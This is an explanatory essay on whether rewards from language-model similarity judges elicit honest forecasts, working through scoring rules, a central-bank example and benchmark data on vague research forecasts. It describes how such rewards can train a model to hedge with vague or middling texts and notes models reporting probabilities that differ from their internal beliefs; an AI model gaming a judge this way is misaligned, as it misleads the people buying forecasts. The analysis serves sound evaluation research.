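# Can rewards judged by language model similarity elicit honest forecasts?

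## What does it mean to pay for an honest forecast?

A probability forecast states how likely each possible outcome of an uncertain event is, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 40% chance that a central bank raises interest rates. The forecast is honest when the stated probabilities match what the forecaster believes. Anyone who pays for forecasts, ranks forecasters or trains a computer model to forecast needs a formula that scores each forecast once the outcome is known, and some formulas reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of which formulas do this when the forecast consists of probabilities. Language models now make it practical to score forecasts written in ordinary sentences too, by rating how similar each one is to a description of what happened. It is much less settled whether honesty is still the best strategy under this kind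 of scoring.

The worry goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Brier worked. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that a forecaster who knows the grading formula may end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to work out the weather. He wanted a formula that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and he proposed one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

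### Proper scoring rules

The forecaster's *belief*, p, is the set of probabilities that the forecaster gives to the possible outcomes. The *report*, r, is what the forecaster submits. The difficulty is that r can differ from p. A *scoring rule* S(r, y) is a formula that turns a report and an outcome y into a payment. The forecaster wants a high payment, but nobody knows y at the time of reporting, so the forecaster can only compare reports by their *expected score*. This is the sum of the payments for each possible outcome, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives to that outcome.

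*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. The condition must hold for every belief the forecaster might have, because the rule's designer does not know what the forecaster believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the idea. It also notes that most recent work reverses the sign and treats the score as a penalty to minimise, which is equivalent.

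For a language model, "belief" is shorthand for whatever probabilities its internal computation supports, which may differ from those in its answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of a forecasting model. The classifiers' probabilities were much better calibrated, meaning they matched observed frequencies more closely, than the probabilities the model wrote out. The classifiers learned from which forecasts turned out right, so their success does not prove that they detected the model's belief, but it does suggest that a model, like a person, can report a probability that differs from its belief.

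For a yes-or-no event, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let r be the stated probability. The Brier score, written as a reward in the way that Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, write it, is

S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)².

Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance. If she reports r, her expected score is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.3 × [1 − r²] = 0.79 − (r − 0.7)².

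The squared term on the right is how much she expects to lose by misreporting her belief. It is zero only at r = 0.7, so she does best by saying 70%, and it grows as her report moves away from her belief in either direction. The same algebra works for any belief p, with an expected loss from misreporting of (r − p)², so the rule is strictly proper.

Now change one detail and pay her 1 minus the absolute error, 1 − |r − y|. This looks just as fair, since it too gives full pay for certainty in the right outcome and nothing for certainty in the wrong one. But her expected score becomes

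0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

a straight line that climbs all the way to r = 1. Every percentage point of exaggeration adds to her expected pay, and she should say 100%.

| Report, when the belief is 70% | Expected Brier score | Expected pay of 1 minus absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | **0.79** | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | **0.70** |

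*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives the general result that, under absolute error, the best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it. A forecaster who thinks rain is barely more likely than not therefore submits the same number as one who is nearly sure of it, and the buyer learns only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below one half.

A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose the pay is 1 when the stated probability falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. The forecaster who believes 70% then expects 0.7 whether she says 51%, 70% or 100%. Honesty maximizes her expected pay, but so does any other answer above one half, so a buyer who wants her actual number has no particular reason to expect it.

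Brier illustrated his method with ten forecasts of rain, using a penalty that sums the squared errors over both classes, "rain" and "no rain", so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, whereas saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time 0.44. Telling wet occasions from dry ones therefore reduced the penalty much more than knowing the right overall frequency did. Some of Brier's colleagues at the Weather Bureau objected when they tried the method, and he attributed part of the objection to disillusionment at finding how seldom they could forecast rain with any confidence.

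Under the other standard rule, the *log score*, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This rule is also strictly proper.

### Forecasts in words

Brier's formula requires a list of possible outcomes, fixed in advance, of which exactly one will happen. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain, automatically provide one, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the Brier score as the most common way to grade forecasts on them.

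Many of the questions people most want answered come with no list of possible answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained language models on about 50,000 questions that another model had generated from news articles, such as who would become the next prime minister of Ukraine. They argue that the most important things to foresee, such as scientific breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks, are often possibilities nobody had thought to write down. Predicting future research is even more open-ended. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the machine-learning literature on a topic up to a cutoff date and asked for five ideas that later papers would take up. They note that valid future ideas "cannot be exhaustively enumerated" and that several can come true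 at once.

A definite event can still be described in more than one way. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a question whose recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", to which a model might reply "the FBI" or "F.B.I." In such cases, a program that compares strings of characters rejects some correct answers and accepts some incorrect ones.

Someone or something has to compare the report with the *outcome text* y, the written description of what happened. A human reader could do this but is slow and expensive, so the usual choice is a *judge*, a language model or other learned measure that takes both texts and returns an assessment.

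Judges do two different jobs. One is to give a *match verdict*, a yes or no to the question whether the report says the same thing as the outcome text. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends this procedure for testing language models in general: the model answers freely, and a judge that holds the reference answer decides whether the two agree. Chandak and colleagues grade their forecasters in this way, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton". The two judges they used agreed on about 97% of responses, and their manual checks found each judge right at least 95% of the time. Those answers were short, usually one to three words and most often a name or a place, which is about as easy as the job gets. (Their forecasters also state a probability that the answer is right, which brings the Brier score back in.)

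The other job is to give a *similarity score*, s(r, y), a graded rating from 0 to 1 of how close the report is to the outcome text. Such scores have long been used to evaluate machine-written text. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the metrics progressed from counting shared words, to comparing numerical representations of meaning, to having language models read both texts. According to the paper, these metrics are increasingly used as targets for optimisation as well as for evaluation. When a metric is a target, a forecaster or a training process can gain by exploiting its quirks.

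A threshold can turn graded ratings into a verdict, as it does in the research-forecasting benchmark. The benchmark's judge rates each pairing of a predicted idea and a later paper from 0 to 3 on three points: whether the problem is the same, whether the method is the same, and how specifically the paper realises the idea. A pairing counts as a match if the problem and method scores add up to at least 5 and the specificity score is at least 2. In one worked example, the forecast was an automated search, planned over several turns of conversation, for prompts that defeat a language model's safety training. Two later papers each scored 3 for problem and 2 for method. The one whose system chose among a fixed set of attack tactics scored 2 for specificity and counted as a match. The other, whose system discovered its own tactics, scored 1 and did not count. The two pairings received opposite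 verdicts although their ratings differed by only one point. A forecaster rewarded by verdict gets nothing for a near miss, while one rewarded by similarity gets something for every near miss.

Graded similarity rewards, the second kind, are already used in training. In *UniDoc*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long documents full of tables and charts. For textual answers, the prompt tells the judge to "assign a semantic similarity score" from 0, when the answer and the reference have nothing in common, to 1, when they are fully equivalent. Numerical answers get 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The system does not forecast, though. The answer to each question is in the document, and a model that has found it gains nothing by making it vaguer. A forecaster can study all the available evidence and still be left with several possible outcomes, each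 described by a different text, and a report can be somewhat similar to all of those texts.

A reward affects a model through reinforcement learning fine-tuning. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, a language model that can already write produces a batch of answers to each prompt, and a reward signal marks which are good. The training algorithm then shifts the model's parameters to make the well-rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. This process doesn't require the model to desire money. If vague answers earn more reward on average than honest ones, training pushes the model towards vague answers, much as payment by the same formula would push a human forecaster who had studied it.

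### A central bank decision

We can compare the different ways of paying with a small invented example. A central bank is about to announce its interest rate decision. The forecaster believes the probability is 0.40 that the bank will raise rates, 0.35 that it will cut them and 0.25 that it will hold them.

If the buyer accepted numbers, the case would be routine, because the three outcomes can be listed. The buyer could pay 1 minus the sum of squared errors over the three outcomes, which is Brier's penalty turned into a reward. The honest report (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) would then have an expected score of 0.345, compared with 0.333 for spreading the probability evenly and −0.20 for declaring a raise certain.

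Suppose instead that the forecaster must submit one of four short texts, and that the reward is the judge's similarity score. Three of the texts each name a decision (raise, hold or cut), and the fourth reads "the bank will adjust policy to the data". A text that names a decision scores 1 if the bank takes it. A raise and a cut are opposites, so they score only 0.2 against each other, while a hold lies between them and scores 0.4 against either. The vague text neither describes nor conflicts with any of the decisions, and it scores 0.6 whatever the bank does.

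| Text submitted | Bank raises (belief 0.40) | Bank cuts (belief 0.35) | Bank holds (belief 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank will raise rates" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "The bank will cut rates" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "The bank will hold rates" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "The bank will adjust policy to the data" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A judge that gave match verdicts would fill the first three rows with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The fourth row would be all zeros if the judge required a match to name the decision, and all ones if it only required that nothing in the text be wrong.

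An *honest forecast* states the forecaster's actual belief, including its uncertainty, for example "a raise is slightly more likely than a cut, 40% against 35%, and there is a one-in-four chance of no change". None of the four texts does that. The first three each give one possibility and leave out the uncertainty. The vague text is not false and will not look false after the announcement, but a forecaster who was 98% sure of a raise could submit the same text, so the buyer learns nothing from it about what the forecaster believes. Given the numbers in the table, similarity pay also favours the vague text.

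## Which report earns the most when pay is similarity to the outcome?

If the forecaster in the central bank example submits the text r, her expected pay is

A(r) = Σ p(y) × s(r, y), summed over the possible outcomes y,

and the *similarity-maximising report* is the text with the largest A(r). For "the bank will raise rates" the sum is

0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.57.

The belief enters this formula only as a set of weights. No term depends on whether r states that belief.

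| Text submitted | Probability of the decision it names | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank will adjust policy to the data" | names none | **0.60** |
| "The bank will raise rates" | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "The bank will hold rates" | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| "The bank will cut rates" | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The vague text wins by 0.03, and the forecaster need not have studied the bank at all to collect it.

The order of the last two rows is odder, because "hold" pays more than "cut" even though a hold is less likely. "Hold" earns 0.4 when it is wrong, whereas "cut" earns only 0.2 if the bank raises. If h is the probability of a hold, the expected pay for "hold" is 0.4 + 0.6h, however the remaining probability is split between a raise and a cut. If a raise and a cut are equally likely and the buyer has removed the vague text from the list, "hold" has the highest expected pay of the three remaining texts whenever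 h exceeds 0.25. A forecaster who puts 36% on a raise, 36% on a cut and 28% on a hold therefore maximizes her expected pay by predicting a hold, the outcome she thinks least likely.

A middling answer is also *hedging*, even when its wording is specific. If a buyer forbids vague language, a forecaster can still stay fairly close to every outcome by giving a middling answer.

### How sure the forecaster must be before she commits

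The vague text stops paying once the forecaster is confident enough in one decision. Let q be her belief in a raise, v the score of the vague text, and m the average similarity of "raise" to the other decisions, weighted by how likely each is if the bank does not raise. Committing to "raise" has an expected pay of q + (1 − q)m, which beats v when

q > (v − m) / (1 − m).

If the probabilities of a cut and a hold stay in their original ratio of 35 to 25, m is about 0.28 and the threshold is about 0.44. Our forecaster's 0.40 is just below that. If the judge gave the vague text 0.7 instead of 0.6, the threshold would rise to about 0.58.

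The value of v matters more than the threshold for one decision suggests. Each possible belief about three outcomes is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one outcome, so we can measure the effect of v by the share of the triangle's area where the vague text is the best report.

| Score of the vague text | Belief in a raise needed to commit | Share of all beliefs for which the vague text pays best |
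|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 93% |

These shares describe the geometry of the example and do not measure how often real forecasters hold such beliefs. They depend steeply on the vague text's score. A small increase in the scores of vague texts, which a reader of individual ratings might not notice, can make hedging usually the best report instead of rarely. Below a score of 0.55, the vague text is never the best report in this example, because for every belief at least one of the three specific texts has an expected pay of 0.55 or more.

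Open-ended questions probably make the problem worse. The threshold applies to the probability of a single outcome, and a forecaster who sees twenty plausible outcomes may not give any of them 44%. A text describing one specific outcome would then earn mostly partial credit for near misses, so a text written to be similar to all of them could easily earn more.

### The property that a score rewards

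Similarity pay, like other payment formulas, rewards the forecaster for reporting some summary of her belief. Statisticians call such a summary a *property*. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) says that a score elicits a property if reporting the property's value is the forecaster's uniquely best choice, whatever her belief. The mean, the median and the most likely outcome are all properties of a belief.

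A forecaster reports a number r, such as her forecast of next year's inflation rate. If the penalty is the squared error, her expected penalty is the variance of her belief plus (r − mean)². Her report doesn't affect the variance, so she reports her mean. If the penalty is the absolute error, raising r slightly increases the penalty for every outcome below r and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above r. These effects balance when half of her probability lies on each side of r, so she reports her median.

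This explains why squared error drew out the rain forecaster's 70% and absolute error drew out 100%. With rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0, her mean is 0.7 and her median is 1. Squared error recovers her whole belief only because a belief about a yes-or-no event is a single number, which equals the mean. With a richer set of outcomes, the mean is one of many summaries of the belief. Squared error belongs to a family of formulas that elicit the mean, identified by a 1971 theorem of Savage that Gneiting (2009) sets out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Apart from a constant factor, it is the only formula in the family that treats forecast and outcome symmetrically.

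The same is true of texts chosen from a list. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting Truthful Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions*, study a respondent who must select one answer about an uncertain event and is paid according to that answer and the outcome. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, give the simplest case. A buyer who wants to know whether sun, rain or snow is most likely tomorrow pays 1 if the answer matches the weather and 0 if not. The expected pay for each answer is its probability, so the best answer is the most likely outcome, or mode. The finite list matters because, as Frongillo and Waggoner report, Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score elicits the mode of a belief spread over a continuous range.

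*An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2019) defines a score's property as the map from each belief to its best reports, so choosing a score's formula also fixes its property. A buyer may ask for an honest account of the forecaster's uncertainty, but if the pay is similarity, the best reply is still the text with the highest expected similarity. That text is a kind of centre of the belief, as the median is for numbers, where the judge's similarity scores determine which texts count as near.

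Similarity pay rewards the forecaster for reporting this central text honestly. Gneiting proves a general version of this result. Suppose the forecaster reports her probabilities, and the buyer works out the best text for them and pays her by its similarity to the outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, because the buyer optimises for her and false probabilities can't raise her expected pay. But it is not strictly proper, because some false reports earn her just as much. If she reports her true 40, 35 and 25%, the buyer submits the vague text and she expects 0.60. She also expects 0.60 if she reports 49% for a raise, 49% for a cut and 2% for a hold, because the buyer picks the same text. Similarity pay therefore gives her no reason to report accurate probabilities beyond what the buyer needs to find the central text.

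The designer cannot discourage hedging by multiplying every payment by a positive constant, or by adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, neither changes the ranking of reports. A bonus for questions with surprising outcomes therefore does not help, nor does grading on a curve if the curve shifts all scores for a given outcome by the same amount.

Multiplying pay by a factor that varies with the outcome does change the best report, usually for the worse. Gneiting shows that the forecaster then does best by acting as if each outcome's probability had been multiplied by that outcome's factor. Suppose the judge halves every text's score whenever the bank raises or cuts, perhaps because those announcements are longer and contain more details for a short forecast to miss. "Raise" now has an expected pay of 0.335, the vague text 0.375 and "hold"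 0.40. To maximize her expected pay, the forecaster should predict a hold, even though she considers it the least likely decision.

### A score can favour the uninformed

Gneiting simulated what happens when the score does not suit the forecasting task. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a highly volatile asset 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and always reports the correct mean. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05.

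The statistician knows everything anyone could know about the next day's value, but the optimist and the pessimist, who each repeat a constant, each beat her on some error measures. She has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than she does, at 0.96 against 0.97. The optimist has the lowest average relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

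Part of the trouble is that the score rewards a different report from the one the statistician gives. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the same knowledge but adapts his report to the scoring formula. Under absolute error he reports 0.455 times the mean, which is the median, and his average error drops to 0.86. Under relative error he reports 2.366 times the mean, and his average error is 0.75. He beats both constant forecasters, and his reports still vary with what he knows.

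The absolute percentage error divides the miss by the actual value. The asset is often worth almost nothing, and on those days any sizeable forecast produces an enormous percentage error, so the expected error shrinks as the forecast approaches zero. Mr. Bayes therefore does best to report a tiny constant every day, which Gneiting sets at 0.0000000001. His average error is 1.00, while the statistician's is about 258,000. Like "the bank will adjust policy to the data", this report is the best-informed forecaster's choice but contains none of his information. In a 1995 survey of businesses by Mentzner and Kahn, which Gneiting cites, 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error to evaluate forecasts.

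Gneiting recommends that a buyer either tell forecasters the scoring formula in advance or name the property wanted and use a score that elicits it. Disclosure makes the competition fair because everyone can then give the report that scores best, as Mr. Bayes does. But if the best report under the disclosed formula is a constant, it still doesn't reveal what the forecaster believes.

### Working back from the text to the belief

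A designer might reply that the distortion doesn't matter if it is predictable, because a buyer who knows the rule and knows that forecasters respond to it can infer their beliefs from their reports.

A buyer can sometimes undo the distortion. Under absolute error, a buyer who knows the general shape of the simulated asset's distribution can divide Mr. Bayes's report by 0.455 and recover his mean exactly. Gneiting attributes the general result to Osband. If a score elicits some property, relabelling the reports one-to-one gives a score that elicits the relabelled property. Distortion in itself is therefore harmless, as long as different beliefs lead to different reports.

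Under similarity pay, the expected pay for each text is a linear function of the forecaster's probabilities. With three possible outcomes, the forecaster's possible beliefs form a triangle, and the beliefs at which two texts tie form a straight line across it. These lines divide the triangle into flat-sided regions, and a different text has the highest expected pay in each region. Borgwardt and Frongillo describe this pattern as a *power diagram*, a division of space in which each point belongs to the nearest of several sites after an adjustment for the sites' weights. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) proves that, when there are finitely many possible reports, some score elicits a property if and only if the regions of belief that share a report form a power diagram.

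When the vague text scores 0.6, the beliefs that lead a forecaster to submit it form a small triangle, but they still differ in ways that matter. A forecaster who puts 49% on a raise, 49% on a cut and 2% on a hold is almost certain that rates will move but has no idea which way. One who puts 35% on a raise, 33% on a cut and 32% on a hold thinks there is nearly a one-in-three chance that rates won't change. A bond trader would want to treat these two forecasts quite differently. Yet both forecasters submit "the bank will adjust policy to the data", and the buyer can't tell them apart, even with full knowledge of the scoring rule. If the vague text scored 0.8, the buyer could narrow the forecaster's belief only to a region covering 72% of the full triangle of possible beliefs.

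The specific texts have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. A forecaster could write "The bank will raise rates" when 45% sure or when 99% sure.

A buyer who has the complete set of reported probabilities can always compute the central text from them, but cannot recover them from the central text alone. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate $\Gamma$-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) points out more generally that such a set is enough to compute any property that takes finitely many values, including properties that no score elicits directly.

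A buyer can learn more about a forecaster's beliefs by collecting more than one report. The standard example is variance. Frongillo and Waggoner explain that no score elicits it from a single report, because when two beliefs share the same value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must share it too. Two beliefs that are each certain of a different number both have zero variance, but a half-and-half mixture of them does not. A buyer can still elicit the mean and the mean of the square, and calculate the variance from those. A buyer of forecasts in words could likewise elicit numbers by asking the same forecaster to choose a text under several different similarity tables. If our forecaster would write "raise" when the vague text paid 0.56 but switch to the vague text when it paid 0.58, her expected pay for "raise" must lie between those two figures. This method requires the buyer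 to control the table, which a buyer who has handed the scoring to a language model does not.

### Writing the probabilities into the text

The more natural reply is that the forecaster can write "40% raise, 35% cut, 25% hold" instead of choosing between four bare sentences, and the judge can read these probabilities.

What that achieves depends on what the judge does with the numbers. Suppose it does something that sounds reasonable and gives partial credit in proportion: each decision's similarity to the outcome, weighted by the probability stated for it. If the bank raises, the honest text would score 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.57. Averaging over what the bank might do, the forecaster's expected pay is

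0.40 × 0.57 + 0.35 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.551.

That is less than the 0.57 she would get by writing "100% raise", and less than the 0.60 she would get for saying nothing. Her expected pay is an average of the expected pay for naming each decision, weighted by her stated probabilities, so she maximises it by putting all the weight on the decision with the highest expected pay. Absolute error failed in the rain example for the same reason. A forecaster who picks one of the three decisions at random, using the probabilities she believes, and submits the text that names it has the same expected pay, so she too loses by following her beliefs.

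Suppose instead that the judge extracts the three numbers and applies Brier's formula to them. The forecaster then does best by reporting honest probabilities, because Brier's rule is proper. But the score no longer uses the similarity rating. Honest probabilities in the text help the forecaster only if the judge scores them by a proper rule. A judge told only to rate how close the forecast is to the outcome has no such rule, so how it treats "40%" is an accident of its training.

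Another option is to keep the similarity measure and correct the reward formula that uses it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) describes kernel scores, which do this by adding a second term for how far apart the forecaster's own possible outcomes are.

### When the harm is small

Similarity pay can still be useful when forecasters are nearly certain. A forecaster who is 98% sure of a raise expects about 0.99 from predicting one and 0.60 from the vague text, and no plausible increase in the scores of vague texts would change her choice. If well-informed forecasters can be nearly certain of the answers to most questions, the report that maximises similarity will usually name the same outcome as the honest one. It will leave out a few percentage points of doubt, but that may matter little to the buyer.

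A judge that gives vague texts low scores also helps. Our forecaster switches to "raise" once the vague text scores less than 0.57. She then names the outcome she thinks most likely, which tells the buyer more than before but still leaves out the 40%. This doesn't fix the middling answer, because "hold" is already specific. Lowering the partial credit for wrong decisions does. If every wrong decision scored 0, the judge would in effect be giving match verdicts, and only the most likely outcome would earn the most. But this would also remove the credit for near misses, which was the reason for using graded similarity.

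How much harm remains depends on how the forecast is used. A buyer who wants one sentence for a briefing, and has no decision that depends on the difference between 45% and 95%, loses little by paying for a central text. But an insurer setting a premium buys a forecast specifically to learn that difference.

### The same calculation in machine translation

Machine translation has a procedure that computes the similarity-maximising report on purpose, called *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. A translation model assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible translations of a sentence, and its single most probable output is not necessarily a good one. The procedure draws a sample of translations from the model, say a hundred, and treats each of them in turn as a candidate. It scores the candidate's similarity to every translation in the sample, averages those scores, and outputs the candidate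 with the highest average. In symbols, it chooses the r that maximises

(1/N) × Σ s(r, yᵢ), summed over the N sampled translations yᵢ,

which is A(r) with the model's sample standing in for the belief. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss, here 1 minus the similarity, and a "Bayes rule" in decision theory is the choice that makes the expected loss as small as possible.

Choosing the central text makes sense for translation, where the user wants one good sentence and doesn't need the model's probabilities. Most of the sampled translations say the same thing in different words, and a candidate that resembles many of them is unlikely to contain a strange mistake that only one of them makes. Sampled forecasts, however, disagree about what will happen, so the text closest to all of them may not describe any outcome.

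In the central bank example, the procedure can choose the vague text even if the model writes it only once in a hundred samples. Suppose 40 of the sampled forecasts say raise, 35 say cut, 24 say hold and one says that the bank will adjust policy to the data. If the vague text's similarity is 0.6 to each specific forecast, as before, and 1 to itself, its average is 0.604, against 0.572 for "raise", so the procedure outputs the vague text. The procedure can choose only a text that the model has sampled, so without that one sample it would have output "raise".

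The output depends on the similarity measure as much as on the model. With the same hundred samples, a measure that gives the vague text 0.5 against the specific forecasts makes the procedure output "raise". If a wrong number or name barely changes the score, the choice between candidates that differ only in such details depends on whatever does affect it, such as length or common phrasing. A high average score on the measure used to select the text is weak evidence of quality, because the procedure chose the text for that score. A second measure or a human reader may rank the candidates differently.

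## Do vague forecasts score better with language model judges in practice?

The result in the central bank example depended on the judge's score for the vague text, and that score was an assumption. Real judges might give vague forecasts much less credit. The best data on this come from Li and colleagues' research-forecasting benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, because they rated how broad the forecasts were separately from how well they scored.

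### Forecasts of machine-learning research

The benchmark covers 52 machine-learning topics, such as federated learning and medical imaging, and twelve monthly cutoff dates from July 2024 to June 2025. Each pairing of a topic and a cutoff is one episode, for a total of 624. In each episode, the model submits five ranked ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an approach. The ideas then have about four months to come true, during which an average of 313 new papers on the topic appear.

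A search program finds the ten new papers whose text is closest to each idea. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates each pairing of idea and paper on problem, method and specificity, then applies the threshold described earlier. Each idea earns credit from the first passing paper that no higher-ranked idea has used. The main measure, *Hit@5*, is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas earns credit. *Precision@5* is the share of all idea slots that earn credit.

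The researchers tried several ways of presenting the literature to the model. "Direct" shows up to 20 recent abstracts. "Retrieval" selects up to 20 past papers for their relevance to recent work, and "Memory" combines recent abstracts with eight bullet points on older papers. "Summary" condenses up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph of about eight sentences, and the model forecasts from that paragraph alone.

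With Summary, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a Hit@5 of 0.756, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had 0.949. From these scores alone, the small model would seem much better at predicting research.

Li and colleagues then took 832 forecasts, one per topic from each of 16 combinations of model and strategy. GPT-4.1-mini rated them without seeing any later papers, match results or model names. It gave each forecast four scores from 0 to 3, for how specific the problem, method and setting were and how testable the idea was. A forecast's *generality* is 12 minus the total of these scores, so a higher number means a broader forecast. GPT-4.1's Summary forecasts averaged 3.58 and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 6.58. The largest gap was in testability, where GPT-4.1 averaged 2.12 and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.06.

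| Model and strategy | Generality (0 to 12) | Hit@5 | Precision@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Direct | 1.08 | 0.487 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4.1, Retrieval | 1.87 | 0.696 | 0.257 |
| GPT-4.1, Memory | 2.50 | 0.729 | 0.267 |
| GPT-4.1, Summary | 3.58 | 0.756 | 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Direct | 3.87 | 0.571 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Retrieval | 5.04 | 0.769 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Memory | 5.60 | 0.869 | 0.412 |
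| Qwen2.5-7B, Summary | 6.58 | 0.949 | 0.528 |

Within each model, the more general a strategy's forecasts are, the higher its Hit@5, across four strategies. The same is true of the larger Qwen2.5-14B. A fifth strategy, which forecasts from clusters of papers, breaks the pattern, but it often leaves some of its five slots empty. The pattern is weaker between models. Qwen2.5-7B's Direct forecasts are slightly more general than GPT-4.1's Summary forecasts, yet their Hit@5 is 0.571 against 0.756, so generality alone can't explain the differences in Hit@5.

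The link also appears among individual forecasts. Across four groups ordered from least to most general, the share of forecasts that matched a later paper was 20.5%, 22.9%, 34.6% and 40.6%. The correlation between generality and matching is only 0.17, so generality accounts for about 3% of the variation in which forecasts matched. But correlations with a yes-or-no result tend to be small, and the match rate roughly doubles from the least general group to the most general.

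Some of this would happen even with a perfect judge, because a broad claim is true in more possible futures than a narrow one and so should match more often. The problem is that the benchmark gives a broad match the same score as a narrow one.

### Does breadth cause the higher scores?

Li and colleagues do not claim that breadth raises the match rate, because broad and narrow forecasts in their sample also differ in model, strategy and topic, any of which could affect the rate. For example, the Direct prompt tells the model to keep each idea "specific, technical, and non-generic", which may partly explain why Direct forecasts are the narrowest. The researchers considered comparing GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 forecasts of equal generality, but the two sets barely overlap in generality, so the result would have depended on a few cases. They recommend writing a broader and a narrower version of the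 same idea and judging both against the same papers. The next section covers rewriting tests of roughly this kind, in which hedged versions of a text scored higher.

When Li and colleagues required a match to have the top specificity score of 3 instead of at least 2, Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 in Hit@5 shrank only from 0.192 to 0.163. They explain why this isn't evidence that the small model forecasts better. The specificity score measures how fully a particular paper realises the forecast, and a forecast that commits to very little is easy to realise fully. Under the rubric, the judge should give 1 to a prediction "generic enough to loosely fit" the paper. But the judge decides this while looking at a paper that fits, and the blind ratings show that broad forecasts still passed.

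The result also depends heavily on how a judge separates a 2 from a 3. Take Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model in the same family, with Summary. When GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, the stricter threshold cut its Hit@5 from 0.532 to 0.050. With a second judge, the drop was much smaller, from 0.498 to 0.191. Li and colleagues did not rate this model's forecasts for generality, so its low scores are not evidence for or against the link.

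It is also hard to tell from human labels whether the judge is too generous to broad forecasts, because people disagree about what counts as a match. In an earlier version of the benchmark, eight members of the research group labelled 340 pairings of forecasts and papers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On the 30 pairings that more than one person labelled, their agreement had a kappa of 0.135, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the study's estimate, they accepted about 46% of the pairings that the judge used at the time had called matches. A single expert who reconsidered disagreements after reading the judge's reasoning had accepted 90%. The eight annotators had only brief instructions, while the judge had worked examples, which may explain some of the disagreement.

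None of the prompted models was optimizing for a high score, either. Qwen2.5 writes broadly by default. The data therefore suggest that a forecaster could score higher by being vague, but they don't show that any forecaster became vague for that reason.

### Similarity to a real abstract

IdeaForecastBench turns its ratings into a verdict, but *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the graded score, so it is closer to rewarding forecasts for similarity. In one of its tasks, a model reads the titles and abstracts of the papers that most influenced a real future paper (about three on average) and predicts that paper's title and abstract.

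They score the attempt from 1 to 10 with a measure called LACER. A judge asked only to rate similarity from 1 to 10 has no set standard for what a 4 means, so they define the scale with examples. For a given real abstract, the example of a 1 is one of the earlier papers it drew on, and the example of a 10 is a paraphrase of the abstract. GPT-5 writes the eight abstracts in between, changing one element at a time, such as the task or the model architecture. They give the judge five of these sets of ten examples before it scores anything new.

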